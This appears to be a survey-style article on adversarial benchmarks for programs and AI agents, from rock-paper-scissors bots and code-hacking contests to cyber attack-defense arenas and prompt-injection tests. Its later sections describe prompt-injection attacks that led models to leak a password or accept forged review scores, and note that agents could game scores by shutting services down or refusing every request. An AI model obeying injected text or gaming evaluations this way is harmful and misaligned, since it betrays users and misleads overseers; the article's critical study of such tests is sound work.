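| Beat the predicted move | 4 | 12 | 4 | −8 |
| Assume the opponent expects that | 12 | 4 | 4 | +8 |
| Assume the opponent expects that too | 4 | 4 | 12 | 0 |

Iocaine Powder would switch to the second layer. If the opponent then adapted, that layer's score would fall and the program would switch to another. Recent rounds can matter more than old ones when an opponent adapts, so the program compares the layers' records over several lengths of time.

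The three scores in the table always add up to zero, because in every round one of the three moves wins, one loses and one ties. At least one layer will therefore have a score of zero or higher, even while the program is losing. An opponent that can predict the switching will beat each layer just as Iocaine Powder switches to it. Against such an opponent, the program can fall back on random play, which can't recover earlier losses but on average loses nothing more.

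The fallback matters most against someone who has the source code. According to a post in the forum thread *Rock Paper Scissors Tournaments*, early versions of Iocaine Powder were easy to beat by running a copy of the program and playing the move that beat its choice. The post says a later version detected when it was losing and switched to mostly random play. A forum post is weak evidence about the program's history, but the reasoning is sound, because a copy is only sure to play the same moves as the original if the program makes no random choices.

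Iocaine Powder won all 25 runs of the open competition, according to a verdict quoted in Boing Boing (2002). It came third at the second competition, in July 2000, according to the ICGA, an association for computer games research. By then, entrants had had most of a year to learn from the first competition.

### Rebuilding a program from its games

Iocaine Powder predicts its opponent's moves one at a time, without reconstructing the opponent's code. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) asked language models to attempt that reconstruction by writing a program that makes the same moves as a hidden one.

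The hidden programs come from CodeClash tournaments. For each of five games, 40 varied programs were selected and rated in a tournament, and the top 15 were used as targets, 75 in total. The targets have between 29 and 443 lines of code. Core War, the sixth CodeClash game, was left out because there was no suitable way to compare two programs' actions.

A model has five rounds to rebuild a target. In each round it gets records of the target playing 20 opponents and a list of the positions where its current copy would have acted differently. It then has 30 steps to analyze the records and edit the copy. It can also write up to five probes, which are opponents built to draw out informative behavior. A probe has to reach a position through play, because the model can't set up positions directly.

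GPT-5 wrote a snake for BattleSnake that only avoided walls and other snakes, so that games would last longer and show how the target played in more situations. GPT-5.4-mini often submitted a probe that did nothing.

The score depends on how far the copy's actions are from the target's. In BattleSnake the distance is 0 if both choose the same direction and 1 if they don't. In poker, a raise of 90 chips instead of 100 counts as a small error and a fold as a complete one. Rahmani and colleagues average this distance over positions from new games that the target played. If D₀ is the average for the simple starter program and D is the lowest average that the model's copy reached in any round, then

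share of distance closed = 1 − D/D₀.

If the starter snake's move differs from the target's in 60 of 100 positions and the best copy's move differs in 15, the model has reduced the number of differing moves by 75%.

The twelve models closed between 34% (GPT-oss-120b) and 72% (GPT-5) on average. These figures slightly overstate performance because they use the best round. Depending on the model, the final copy was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of the targets. However, the models had only a basic terminal. When GPT-5.5 used OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, with high reasoning effort, it closed 83%.

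Rahmani and colleagues ran four models with and without probes, and probes lowered the average distance by only 0.013. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved the most, by 0.052. GPT-5.4-mini did worse with probes in BattleSnake, where its average distance was 0.32, compared with 0.21 without them. The models evidently learned mostly from watching ordinary games. Replacing the game records with a written summary of the target's behavior usually made the copies worse, although in Halite it often made them better.

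Higher-rated programs weren't noticeably harder to rebuild than lower-rated ones. The correlation between a target's rating and the difficulty of recovering it was 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But all the targets came from the top 15 of their pools, and in BattleSnake and RoboCode their ratings were within 100 points of each other. A relationship is hard to detect among programs so similar in strength, and the result doesn't show whether a much stronger program would be harder to rebuild. The difficulty scores were also unreliable, because when Gemma 4 31B attempted every target five times, the targets that proved hard varied considerably between runs in three of the five games.

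A close copy of a program may also lack the weakness that an attacker could exploit. KataGo's records from ordinary Go games contained few rings of the kind its attackers later exploited, so a copy could match nearly all of its moves in those games without sharing the flaw. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that rare positions can matter more than their average suggests. Their targets also never changed in response to a probe or tried to hide how they played, whereas Iocaine Powder hides its play by falling back on random moves.

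### What the recovered code is worth

Rahmani and colleagues then had five models write programs to beat some of the targets. Each challenger had five rounds and saw the results after each one, while the target stayed the same. Some challengers got only the rules of the game, some got the recovered code, and some got the target's true code.

All five models' average win rates were lowest when they played blind, higher with the recovered code and highest with the true code. So an imperfect copy is useful. But the experiment used only the five targets per game that the models had recovered best, so a typical copy would probably help less.

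Seeing the opponent's true code might have helped challengers more than the experiment suggests, because Rahmani and colleagues told them in the prompt to write robust code first and that a well-designed bot would "outperform a fragile exploit". The researchers wanted to discourage tricks that work against one exact program and fail after a small change to it, which makes sense for studying how models use information about an opponent. But in a benchmark where submitted programs never change, a fragile exploit works every time, and an agent whose only goal is to win has no reason to avoid it.

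Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that weaker models benefit more. Part of their evidence is that each model tended to gain more against targets it had done worse against blind, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.81. Correlations like these can easily arise by chance. The gain is the win rate with the code minus the blind win rate, so bad luck in the blind games raises the gain by as much as it lowers the blind rate. If the two win rates were unrelated and varied equally, the correlation would be −0.71.

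The changes from round to round are more convincing. Seeing the opponent's actual code gave GPT-5 a large advantage at first, but this shrank toward zero as the programs it wrote without the code improved. DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast barely improved without the code, so their advantage from seeing it lasted. A capable model can apparently learn much of what it needs from a few rounds of results.

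### When CodeClash rivals can read each other's code

The targets in RevengeBench did not change, but in the open-code version of CodeClash both sides could rewrite their own code. Before each edit phase, Yang and colleagues gave each model a read-only copy of the code its rival had used in the previous round. Three models took part, and each pair played ten tournaments of 15 rounds.

| Model | Rounds in which it read its rival's code | Rounds won | Change from closed code |
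|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.8% | 74.6% | +7.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.3% | 53.2% | −1.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.9% | 22.7% | −5.5 points |

The model that read its opponents' code the least gained the most, but the changes are too small to show that reading code is useless or harmful. Each model played only 20 tournaments, and in most CodeClash games one side tends to win nearly all the rounds of a tournament. GPT-5's gain was about 23 rounds out of 300, or roughly one and a half tournaments.

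The three models' results are also linked, since each round one model wins is a round its opponent doesn't. GPT-5 may have made good use of the few times it looked at its rivals' code, or its rivals may have read its code and made changes that left their own programs worse. The second explanation is more plausible for Gemini, which rarely tested its changes in the main experiment, than for Claude, which tested them more often than any other model.

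The game was Core War according to the paper's main text, but Halite according to its appendix. Halite seems much more likely, because with closed code GPT-5 won 66.8% of its rounds and Claude 55.0%, which matches the order of their Halite ratings. In Core War, Claude was rated 442 points above GPT-5 and should have been far ahead.

Access to a rival's code is also less useful when the rival can edit it between rounds. A model writes a counter to the program its rival submitted in the last round, but the rival may have changed that program by the time they play. The experiment gave all the models access at once. Giving access to only one model in each pair, and switching which one has it, would directly measure the benefit of reading the rival's code.

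### Game Arena and the weak players at the table

In Game Arena, language models play poker instead of writing programs to play it, partly as a test of opponent modeling. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had ten models play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, with 20,000 hands for each of the 45 pairs, or 900,000 in total.

Each episode had 100 hands, and a model could read the full history of the earlier hands in that episode. Both players' cards were revealed after each hand, even if someone had folded. Normally a player who folds never finds out whether the other was bluffing. Models were prompted to play close to equilibrium by default and to depart from it when they noticed a weakness in their opponent.

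To reduce the effect of luck, the models played every 100-hand sequence of cards twice, swapping seats the second time. If one model was dealt two aces against two kings, it later played the kings against the aces. Some luck remains because the models make different decisions the second time and end up in different situations.

In the next table, winnings are in big blinds per 100 hands. The other columns give how often each model folded or re-raised when its opponent opened the betting with a raise.

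| Model | Winnings | Folded to a raise | Re-raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 8% | 35% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 13% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 23% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 14% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 34% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | 24% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | 44% | 6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | 23% | 31% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | 21% | 18% |

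GPT-5.2 won between 57% and 76% of its matches against each of its nine opponents. Grok 4 came third in winnings but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. One of those was GPT-5 mini, which it beat in 90% of their matches, the most one-sided result in the tournament.

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that Grok 4 won large amounts in its good pairings. A single very weak opponent can give a player a high average. A player that wins 300 big blinds per 100 hands from one opponent and loses 5 to each of the other eight averages +28.9, slightly more than Grok 4 did, so it would look like one of the best players in the field despite losing to almost all of its opponents.

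Another possibility is that Grok 4 made money in some of the pairings where it lost most of the matches. The win rates don't reflect how much was won or lost in each match. A player who loses 10 big blinds in each of six matches and wins 30 in each of the other four has won only 40% of the matches but is 60 big blinds ahead. Grok 4's frequent re-raising would tend to produce such results, because big pots would decide the outcome. The total winnings and match records can't show which explanation is right, but the winnings for each pairing could.

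Either way, Grok 4's total is not good evidence of sound play, because it might have been much lower without GPT-5 mini in the field, even if Grok 4 had played the same way. GPT-5.2's record is better evidence because it doesn't depend on one weak opponent. But as with the poker bots of 2016, a good record doesn't rule out heavy losses to a new opponent.

It is just as hard to tell whether Grok 4 was targeting particular opponents' weaknesses. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that its re-raising worked mainly by exploiting weaker opponents. Grok 4 could have re-raised more against opponents that folded too often, but it could equally have re-raised everybody, with the weaker models responding badly. An average of 57% across all opponents is consistent with both explanations.

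Gemini 3 Pro's folding would make a good test of whether a model learns from the history. The blinds were 1 and 2 chips, so the first player could raise to 4 by adding 3 chips to the 3 already in the pot. That raise breaks even when the opponent folds half the time, even if the raiser never wins a hand after a call. Gemini folded to 44% of raises, counting all sizes, but the raiser also wins some of the hands that continue, so raising Gemini with almost any cards was probably profitable. A model that was learning should have raised more often against Gemini late in an episode than early on.

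The reported results are totals over all 100 hands, so they don't separate what a model already knew about poker from anything it learned about its opponent. Other researchers could compare the first 20 hands of each episode with the last 20, because the full records are public. A more direct experiment would have the same models play with and without the history.

Designers could also measure the two skills separately. A near-equilibrium opponent, like the one in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, gives some idea of how soundly a model plays. For exploitation, they could use simple bots with known flaws, such as one that folds too often. If m is such a bot, v is the value of the game and b is the most that any strategy can earn against m, a model x could get the score

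[u(x, m) − v] / (b − v),

which is 0 for a model that earns only the value of the game and 1 for one that exploits the flaw completely. Using several bots with opposite flaws would show whether the model had adapted or merely had a style that suited one of them.

### Programs that read each other before they move

In rock-paper-scissors, letting an opponent read a program's code can hurt the program but can't help it. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that in some other games, players can do better when each submits a program that receives the other's source code before choosing a move.

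In a single round of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does (5 points instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two ordinary players who each want the most points will both defect and get 1. If both instead submit a program that cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects, they each get 3. A player who submits anything else will face a defector and get at most 1, so neither gains by changing alone. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

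The method also works in other games. With suitable programs, two players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them at least as much as it could guarantee against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Players benefit from making their code readable only when their interests partly coincide. In a two-player zero-sum game, the guaranteed amount is the value of the game for both players, so neither gains from being readable.

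Comparing texts is fragile. Two programs that differ only by one space could end up defecting against each other. A program could instead run its opponent to see what it does, but if the opponent runs the first program in turn, neither ever finishes.

Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) has a simple way out. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program against itself and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, but every step has a chance of ε of ending the chain, so it stops after 1/ε steps on average. It always ends in cooperation, which is then copied all the way back up. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with probability ε, so the defector averages

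5ε + 1(1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε.

With ε = 0.1, it scores 1.4 points instead of the 3 it could have scored by cooperating. The two programs don't need to share any lines of code.

These results show what carefully designed programs can achieve, but people don't always write such programs. In one amateur prisoner's dilemma tournament where entries could read each other's source, the top three entries ignored their opponents' source and chose moves at random, with the winner favoring defection. Reading an opponent's source helps little if most opponents are too complicated to understand or don't respond to being read.

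Language models might be better at this, since they can judge what a program does even if its text is unfamiliar. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), tested how well models predict the behavior of such programs and had the models write their own programs for repeated games. Some of the resulting strategies were cooperative, some maximized their own payoff, and others were deceptive. Comparing texts avoids the danger of deception, because only an identical copy passes the comparison.

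## Opponents that attack the output itself

Sometimes the adversary isn't another player but someone looking for an input that makes the submitted program fail. Suppose an agent writes a function for cash machines, and the function mistakes the PIN 0000 for a blank entry. It handles the other 9,999 PINs correctly. Each random test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the fault, so n tests find it with a probability of

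1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

If a bug is triggered by one input in 10,000, 100 random tests have about a 1% chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 95% would take nearly 30,000 tests. An attacker who reads the code can find the faulty line and write a single test that triggers the bug.

Random tests estimate the share of inputs a program handles correctly, which is 99.99% for the PIN function. An attacker searches for an input that makes the program fail, and the program counts as correct only if the attacker finds none, no matter how many random tests it has passed.

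That standard would be harsh for a photo filter that fails on one picture in 10,000, since nobody gains much by finding that picture, but it is reasonable for a cash machine. Even if the search finds no failure, the program may still be incorrect, just as a failed search for an opponent that beats a Go program doesn't show that none exists.

### Hacking phases in programming contests

Programming contests have long rewarded people for breaking each other's code. In a regular round on the contest site Codeforces, each solution first runs on a limited set of tests. A contestant who passes them can lock the solution, which means giving up the right to change it, and then read other contestants' solutions to the same problem. Finding an input that breaks one of them is called a hack. It earns 100 points, and a failed attempt costs 50. TopCoder, an older site, held a separate challenge phase after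 the coding had ended, with 50 points for a success and a penalty of 25 for a failure. On both sites an attempt is worth making if its chance of success, p, is above one in three, because

100p − 50(1 − p) > 0 when p > 1/3.

The penalty discourages people from submitting random inputs. Codeforces also adds successful hacks to the final tests, so the test suite improves during the contest.

Points for hacks also give people a reason to plant bugs. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected wrong solutions from Codeforces for *Can Language Models Falsify?* and found 21 that fail only when the input contains one particular, unlikely number. The programmers planted these bugs deliberately, perhaps because anyone who knew the number could earn points by hacking the solution.

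In the same study, a language model wrote random test generators from the problem statements alone. The generators ran for up to a minute per solution and broke 58 of the 403 wrong solutions, or 14%. Sinha and colleagues removed these 58 and the 21 with planted bugs, then asked language models to break the remaining 324. The best model, o3-mini, broke fewer than 9%, although judging by its contest rating it could solve about 49% of the problems itself. Showing it a correct solution barely helped.

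Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) reported much higher rates in *CodeHacker*. Their agent runs the target on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, then writes a program that generates the full attack. It broke 64.8% of its targets with DeepSeek V3.2 and 51.4% with GPT-5 mini. Better models probably explain some of the improvement, since DeepSeek broke only 23.8% with its reasoning switched off. But the targets were also different. Shi and colleagues chose wrong solutions that had passed a weak set of tests, whereas Sinha and colleagues had already removed everything that random tests could break.

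Reading a solution's code can help the agent break it. For example, about 0.4% of the solutions compared long texts by using a fixed formula to turn each into a short number, called a hash. Such a program fails if two different texts produce the same hash. Random tests would hardly ever contain such a pair, but an attacker who finds the formula in the code can calculate one, and the agent broke every solution of this kind.

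A hack counts only if the input obeys the problem's rules, a known correct solution handles it, and the target program doesn't. A program written for lists of up to 1,000 numbers isn't wrong just because it fails on a list of a million. To enforce these conditions, Shi and colleagues first had the agent attack the judging software by trying to get illegal inputs and wrong answers accepted, and legal inputs and right answers rejected. They then fixed the flaws it found. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases.

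Adding the hacks to an existing test suite raised the share of wrong solutions it rejected from 85.7% to 96.3% on ordinary problems. If those solutions include the ones the agent had targeted, the gain against new wrong solutions would be smaller. The share of correct solutions that passed fell by about 0.2 percentage points, which Shi and colleagues attribute to hidden bugs in solutions labeled correct. That is plausible, since experts found all 600 hacks in a random sample valid.

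The models' first-attempt success rates fell modestly, by between 1.7 and 3.5 points. GPT-5 mini went from 0.2 points behind Gemini 3 Flash to 0.2 points ahead. Shi and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-5 mini writes more robust code, but the change is far too small to show that.

### Judges that choose their answer late

In an interactive problem, a program must get its information by sending queries to a judge program. An ordinary judge fixes the hidden answer before the first query, while an adaptive judge chooses each reply to keep as many answers as possible consistent with its replies so far. It settles on one answer only when its replies have ruled out all the others.

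For example, a program might have to find a number from 1 to 8 with three yes-or-no questions. A good program halves the range each time. A weaker one first asks whether the number is above 2. If an ordinary judge has picked 1 or 2, the program will find the number easily. Otherwise six numbers remain, and two more questions can separate them into only four groups, so the program can be right about at most four of the six. Altogether it can find six of the eight numbers, so it has a 75% chance of passing a test with a randomly chosen number.

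The program always fails against an adaptive judge. The judge replies that the number is above 2, then answers each later question so that the larger group of possible numbers remains. At least two numbers still fit when the questions run out, so the judge can reveal a different number from the one the program names.

The judge's answers never contradict each other, so a program that makes no random choices would have lost even if the judge had picked the revealed number at the start. The adaptive judge has found a bad case in one game, without trying all eight. A program that picks its questions at random faces a harder opponent, because the judge sees those choices before it settles on a number.

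*InteractBench* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collects 322 interactive problems from programming contests. Its judges adapt only where the original problem statement allows it. In all other problems, the hidden case is one of 100 generated cases and is fixed before the program starts. As with the PIN function, 100 cases can easily miss a rare fault unless the generator is designed to produce difficult ones.

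Li and colleagues couldn't run the contest sites' own judges in bulk, so they had language models write replacements. Each replacement had to match the official verdict on 15 accepted and 15 rejected solutions, and reject another 15 with small errors added. Human experts had to finish the judges for 31 problems.

The tested models date from 2025. Gemini 3 Pro solved 55% of the problems on the first attempt and GPT-5.2 solved 54%, but they solved 37% and 34% of the hard ones. Most failures were wrong answers. Asking too many questions accounted for 12% of Gemini's failures and 10% of GPT-5.2's. It was less common among weaker models, which often failed before reaching the limit on questions.

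These scores combine adaptive and fixed judges, so they don't show whether adaptive ones are harder for language models. The closest figures are for the "game" category, where a program has to plan for the worst case. GPT-5.2 solved 57% of these problems and Gemini 48%, close to their overall rates. Running the same programs against a fixed and an adaptive version of each judge would measure the difference directly.

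### One model writes the patch and another writes the test

*SwingArena* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of hacking to real software. One language model, the submitter, writes a patch, and another, the reviewer, writes a test for it. The submitter gains 1 point if its patch passes every test, including the reviewer's, and loses 1 point if it doesn't. The reviewer gains 1 point if the patch fails its test and loses 1 point if a human programmer's fix also fails it. The models swap roles and play five rounds in each.

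The penalty stops the reviewer from winning with a test that nothing could pass. The reviewer also can't edit the project's code or existing tests, or write a test whose outcome depends on chance. A test that follows these rules can still be unfair. A contest problem defines a right answer precisely, but a software bug may have several good fixes. If the human fix returns an empty list and the submitter's patch returns an error message, a test can accept the first and reject the second even though both solve the problem. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that rejected working solutions in this way.

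Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, which are all old models now. The reported win rates are hard to believe. The paper defines a win as a patch that passes all the checks, so the win rate shouldn't be higher than the average share of checks passed. But when GPT-4o wrote patches against Claude's tests, the paper reports that its patches passed 55% of the project's checks on average and won 90% of the time.

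The 90% seems to come from a formula. Of Claude's tests, 65% passed on the human fix, and 1 − (0.65 − 0.55) is 0.90. The same formula reproduces the win rate in all 16 pairings to the second decimal, and actual counts of wins would be unlikely to match it that closely. Xu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is especially good at writing patches that survive attack, because its win rate was at least 0.90 against every reviewer. But every other submitter's win rate was at least 0.89 against every reviewer. The design is good, but these results don't show which model writes the most robust patches.

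### Contests of attack and defense

In an attack-and-defense contest, every team runs its own copy of the same services, such as a web shop or a mail server. Each team tries to break into the others' copies while repairing its own. The obvious way for a team to cheat is to switch its own services off, because nobody can break into a service that isn't running.

The Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US defense research agency DARPA, had to deal with this problem without human referees making judgment calls. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes the August 2016 final in Las Vegas, where seven computer systems competed with no human help. They had to find flaws in programs they had never seen, prove that the flaws were real, and repair their own copies without breaking them.

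For each service and round, DARPA's scoring multiplied three numbers:

points = 100 × availability × security × evaluation.

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if a repair slowed the service down or broke one of its functions. Security was 2 if no rival had broken in and 1 if any had. Evaluation rose from 1 to 2 with the number of rivals the system had broken into. A system that left a faulty service running and was broken into still got at least 100 points if the service stayed fully available. A system that switched the service off got 0, because the three values were multiplied together and its availability was 0.

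Installing even a good repair took the service down for a round. If the service was under attack, a system that hadn't broken into any rivals lost 100 points in that round, then gained 100 in every later round in which the attack would have succeeded. One such later round was therefore enough to make up the loss. If nobody had found the flaw, the system scored higher by leaving it unrepaired.

CyberArena, built by researchers at 2077AI, UC Berkeley and other institutions, puts language model agents in a similar contest. *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports on the researchers' 466 matches between 12 combinations of model and coding tool. Each match has three 20-minute rounds. In each round, the organizers hide new "flags", pieces of secret data, in both agents' services, and the agents try to capture each other's flags. Repairs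 to the services carry over to later rounds.

The score gives equal weight to capturing flags, keeping one's own and keeping the service available. Automatic checks test whether each service still works properly, not only whether it responds. As under DARPA's rule, this should discourage agents from shutting their services down, but the penalty is milder because the three parts are added instead of multiplied. If a flag that nobody can reach counts as kept, an agent that shuts its service down gets the full third for defense and nothing for availability. An agent that keeps its service working perfectly but loses every flag gets the full third for availability and nothing for defense, which is the same total. An agent that can't protect any of its flags would therefore lose no points by shutting its service down.

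GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.6, Claude Opus 5 scored 73.8, and the open model GLM-5.3 came third with 68.5. Speed of repair seems to have mattered a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol's median time to first repair was 2.3 minutes, while the other agents' medians ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match, GPT-5.6 Sol captured the flag in the first minute. Its opponent, Claude Opus 4.8, found the flaw in its own service and two related ones, but installed all three repairs together after 18.9 minutes.

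机器之心 also compares the matches with ordinary tests, in which nobody defends the target. In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all break in within two attempts on 30 of the 40 tasks, so an ordinary benchmark of those 30 would have scored all three models at 100%. In the third round of matches on the same 30 tasks, their success rates were 52%, 37% and 35%. The other side's repairs must explain some of the drop, but the agents also had less time to attack because they had to defend themselves within the same 20 minutes.

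Results like these support the view in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) that tests of AI hacking ability probably need active defenders. The paper adds that such tests cost much more and that their results depend on how good the defenders are.

The definition of a successful defense can also affect which side looks stronger. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran agents in 23 attack-and-defense contests. Defenders repaired a flaw 54.3% of the time, while attackers gained a first foothold 28.3% of the time, a statistically significant difference. The difference was no longer significant when the researchers counted a defense as successful only if the service also stayed available. With so few contests, that doesn't prove that attack and defense are equally hard, but reporting only the first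 comparison would have been misleading.

### Language models that attack language models

An attacker can also target a language model's output. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document the model has to read, for it to follow. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents Security Arena, a benchmark with 21 scenarios of this kind. In one, the defending model drafts replies to support tickets and must never include a certain referral code. The attacker is another language model, which writes part of the text the defender reads. It gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defender's earlier responses, but the defender starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

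Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender, against one another and against themselves. Each pairing played five battles per scenario, for a total of 945 battles. The table shows how often attacks on each defender succeeded.

| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
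| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The rise could happen even if the attackers learned nothing. An attacker with a 1% chance in each round would succeed about 14% of the time over 15 independent rounds, not far from the rate against Gemini. A separate experiment on three scenarios gives better evidence of learning. All attackers got 15 attempts, but only some could see their earlier attempts and the responses. Those attackers won 13 of 36 battles, while the others won none. The experiment is small, but a difference that large is very unlikely to be chance.

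The models also have opposite weaknesses that the overall rates don't show. In a larger follow-up, attackers got Opus to reveal a secret password in 30 of 60 battles, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. In a scenario where the attacker forged a reviewer's scores to get a paper accepted, the attack succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 60 battles, against GPT-5.4 in one and against Opus in none. A different choice of scenarios could easily have reversed the ranking.

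Jain and colleagues then added a paragraph that told defenders to trust the original task over later text that contradicted it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. The forged scores stopped working completely, but attacks on the password worked as often as before. A defender that distrusts all later text might also ignore a genuine correction, such as a new time for a meeting, and the number of successful attacks doesn't measure that.

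They did measure usefulness in an open competition, where participants wrote the prompts and code around one fixed model, gpt-oss-20b. The 20 submitted defenders and an organizers' baseline also received ordinary, harmless requests, and another language model judged whether each response answered the request and was helpful. The median team passed 96.6% of these requests on the first attempt, so most defenders evidently didn't achieve security by refusing everything. The pass rate across all teams combined was lower, at 92.9%, probably because a few teams did much worse.

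The security part had 18,422 battles, and attackers won about 20% of those that ran properly. The harmless requests came from a separate set of practice tasks, and the results on them cover earlier versions of the teams' defenders. A defender could have done well on these requests and still refused reasonable ones in the 21 scenarios that decided its security score.

### Why a defense score needs a usefulness score

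The easiest way to check a scoring rule is to see how it scores a defender that refuses every request or shuts everything down.

| Contest | How usefulness enters the score | Score for refusing or shutting down |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks on Codeforces | A missing answer counts as wrong | Fails the first test |
| SwingArena | The patch must pass the project's own tests | −1 |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | Security is multiplied by availability | 0 |
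| CyberArena | Availability is a third of the score | Loses that third, may keep the third for defense |
| Security Arena, three leading models | Not included | No successful attacks, a perfect result |
| Security Arena, competition | A separate test with harmless requests | Perfect security, no usefulness |

Such a defender would get full credit only in Security Arena's comparison of the three leading models. Claude Opus 4.6's low rate could therefore reflect good judgment, frequent refusals or both. This problem doesn't arise in the programming contests, because a program can't be secure unless it also gives the right answer.

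Even a usefulness score can be misleading if it is measured only when the agent isn't under attack. For example, an agent might have to summarize 50 emails, one of which contains a planted instruction. One defense ignores the instruction and finishes the summary, while another stops work as soon as it detects something suspicious. Both block the attack, and both may do well on emails without planted instructions, but only the first is much use during an attack. *APEX* (2026) therefore reports three numbers for each defense: how often the agent completes ordinary tasks, how often it completes the user's task during an attack, and how often the attack succeeds.

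Combining such numbers into one score means deciding how much each matters. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.59 for a defense that blocks 99% of attacks but completes 60% of tasks, and 0.86 for one that blocks 90% and completes 95%. The second is better for answering customers' questions, but it lets through ten times as many attacks, which could be unacceptable for an agent that can move money out of bank accounts. Readers need both numbers to judge this.

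A defense can also get credit for stopping attacks it didn't stop. *ACEA* (2026) describes a test in which a deliberately minimal defense got a perfect score against 30 attacks on a language model without blocking any of them, because the model itself refused all 30. ACEA avoids this mistake by recording whether the defense or the model stopped each attack. A simpler check is to run the same attacks with the defense switched off, which here would have shown that it made no difference.

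## How match results become rankings, and how rankings are gamed

A tournament among ten programs produces 45 head-to-head results, and most leaderboards reduce them to one number per program, usually an Elo rating. Arpad Elo devised the rating for chess. People also use it to rank language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, according to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026).

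If two players have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the chance that player i wins is

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^[(rⱼ − rᵢ)/400]).

In the chess part of Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues rated Gemini 3 Pro at 1325 and o3 at 1009. The difference is 316 points, so Gemini should score 1/(1 + 10^(−316/400)), or about 86%, against o3, with a draw counting as half a win. This expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. Game Arena sets its lowest-rated model to 0 and CodeClash uses a base of 1200, so a 1300 on one leaderboard can't be compared with a 1300 on the other.

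The Bradley–Terry model is the same formula written differently. It gives a player with rating r a strength s = 10^(r/400), and player i beats player j with probability sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). Gemini's strength is about 6.2 times o3's, so its probability of beating o3 is 6.2/7.2, which is again 86%.

Elo's original method changes the ratings after every game:

new rating = old rating + K · (result − predicted result),

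where K is usually 16 or 32. If K is 32 and o3 beats Gemini, o3 gains 32 × 0.86, or about 28 points. The final ratings then depend on the order of the games, so Yang and colleagues instead calculated CodeClash's ratings from all the results at once, choosing the ratings that made those results most likely. With this method, every player's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. If every pair plays equally often, the ratings therefore put the players in the same order as their average scores.

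### Cycles and copies

Ratings that give each player a single number can only fit results in which the odds multiply. If A beats B twice as often as it loses, and B beats C three times as often as it loses, A should beat C six times as often as it loses, or 86% of the time. If C usually beats A instead, no set of ratings can fit all three results.

Real programs can beat each other in a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examines two versions of the Go program AlphaGo and a third program, Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings picked the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues got all three right by giving each player two extra numbers that describe cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that someone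 can still manipulate these expanded ratings by adding copies of an entrant.

Entering a copy of a program can distort a ranking. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each wins one match and loses one, so all three average 1/2. Then somebody enters an exact copy of C, and the two copies draw with each other. A beats B but loses to both copies, so its average falls to 1/3. B loses to A but beats both copies, so its average rises to 2/3. Each copy has a win, a loss and a draw, and averages 1/2.

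B now leads only because the pool contains two copies of C, the program it beats. Elo ratings fitted to these results put B 183 points above A, which implies that B beats A 74% of the time, even though B always loses to A. With 100 copies of C, B's average would be 99%.

This can happen without anyone intending it, for example when a company enters several versions of one model or many people submit slightly different versions of a popular program.

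### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called Nash averaging, which uses the same kind of equilibrium weights as policy-space response oracles. Two players each pick an entrant from the results table, and their equilibrium probabilities of picking each entrant become the weights for averaging every entrant's results. If there are several equilibria, Nash averaging uses the one with the most even weights.

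Without the copy, A, B and C each get a weight of 1/3. With the copy, A and B keep their 1/3, and the two copies of C get 1/6 each. B's average is then

1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1/2 + (1/6 + 1/6) × 1 = 1/2,

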